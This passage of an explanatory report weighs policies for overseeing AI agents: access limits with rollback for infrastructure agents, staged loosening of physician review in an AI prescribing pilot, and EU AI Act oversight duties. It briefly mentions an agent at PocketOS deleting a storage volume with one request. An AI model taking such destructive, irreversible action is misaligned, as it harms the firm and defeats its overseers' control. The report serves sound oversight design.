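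Bilal and colleagues turn the idea into an "operational assurance contract" for agents that run networks and cloud services. Each level of autonomy has its own tools for reading data and making changes, and checks that the agent cannot bypass. The contract also specifies spending limits, the evidence required before a change, and who must be able to reverse it. For example, if a website slows down after an update, an agent may search the logs freely and propose switching off a new feature. Separate software checks the change against the company's rules before it takes effect. The change goes to a small share of users first, and the system reverses it automatically if things get worse.

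Limiting access works whatever caused the error. A login that cannot delete a volume protects it equally well from a misunderstanding, a malicious instruction and a typing mistake, without relying on a tired reviewer. The main weakness is that an agent can do plenty of harm with the access it needs. The shop's agent must be able to change prices to do its job, so no restriction on its login will stop it from entering a wrong one. Narrow permissions also interrupt work, which tempts people to grant broad ones.

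A general rule to minimise access fits the steady-rise claim that less permission is always safer. The contract that Bilal and colleagues propose depends on the mismatch claim, because it allows more authority where checks and rollback are strong enough. The contract is a reasonable design, but its effect on losses still needs testing because they found little evidence on agents that change live systems.

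### Loosening supervision in stages

Another policy starts with close supervision and relaxes it as experience accumulates. Suppose a health authority runs a pilot in which an AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review decisions after the prescriptions are issued, and after that they check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

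This approach is attractive because real use provides evidence that no laboratory test can, while early patients have the most protection. If a fifth of the prescriptions were unsuitable, physicians would almost certainly find out within the first 100. But the stages are much too short to rule out rare harm. Even if no serious errors occurred, the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. If the system made a serious error for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500.

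Even these limits assume the physicians catch every error. If they noticed only one unsuitable prescription in five, 100 approvals without a detected error would be compatible with an error rate of 15%. Planting a few unsuitable prescriptions among the real ones would show how closely the physicians were checking. The planted prescriptions would have to be blocked before they reached a pharmacy.

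Weekly samples may also reveal a problem slowly. Suppose that, after an update, the system starts making a serious error for one patient in 200, and physicians check 20 prescriptions a week. They would need ten weeks on average to find the first error. Checking more prescriptions right after each update would help, since the earlier record may not apply to the new version.

The short list of treatments therefore probably protects patients from rare errors more than the 500 reviews do, because it limits the harm that one bad prescription can cause. A pilot that used the same stages for drugs with sudden and irreversible side effects would be far riskier. Once physicians review decisions only afterwards, they can still tell a patient to stop using a cream, but they would learn of a fatal reaction too late to prevent it.

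Staged loosening is closest to the mismatch claim because it assumes that a system can earn more permission. The fit is imperfect because a count of patients measures experience rather than the ability to recover. The middle-peak claim implies a danger that physicians will relax as errors become rarer, and supporters of the cliff-edge principle would avoid the partly supervised stages for this reason. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which an agent must meet minimum standards of consistency and safety before it leaves a test environment, and the standards rise with its autonomy. They note that an agent that completes 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

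### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

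These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the oversight duties are unchanged but now begin on 2 December 2027 for eight listed areas, including recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the deadline is August 2028. This agrees with the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), which gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect.

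Even then, Article 14 will not cover many of the agents in this field. A coding agent that maintains a car rental firm's bookings falls into none of the eight areas, however much damage it could do to the firm. The Act defines high risk mainly by a system's purpose and its possible effects on people's health, safety and rights, so granting an agent autonomy does not by itself bring it under these rules.

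Article 14 comes closest to assuming the mismatch claim, because it requires oversight to match both risk and autonomy. But it relies heavily on people to step in when something goes wrong. A stop button is useful while a system is still doing harm, but it would not have saved the volume at PocketOS, which the agent deleted with a single request. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The check comes before the action, but two people looking at the same misleading image may make the same mistake.

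Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups and fail-safe plans. Neither article specifies what share of errors an overseer must catch, or how quickly. A provider could therefore install a stop button, train its staff and still not know whether they would react within the recovery window.

Regulators could close this gap by requiring providers to plant errors and report how many their overseers corrected in time. That would add to the burden on providers, which is already controversial. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment postponed this problem without fixing it. This test could replace some of the existing paperwork, since a record of overseers correcting 280 of 300 planted errors within the window would be better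 evidence of effective oversight than a written description of procedures.
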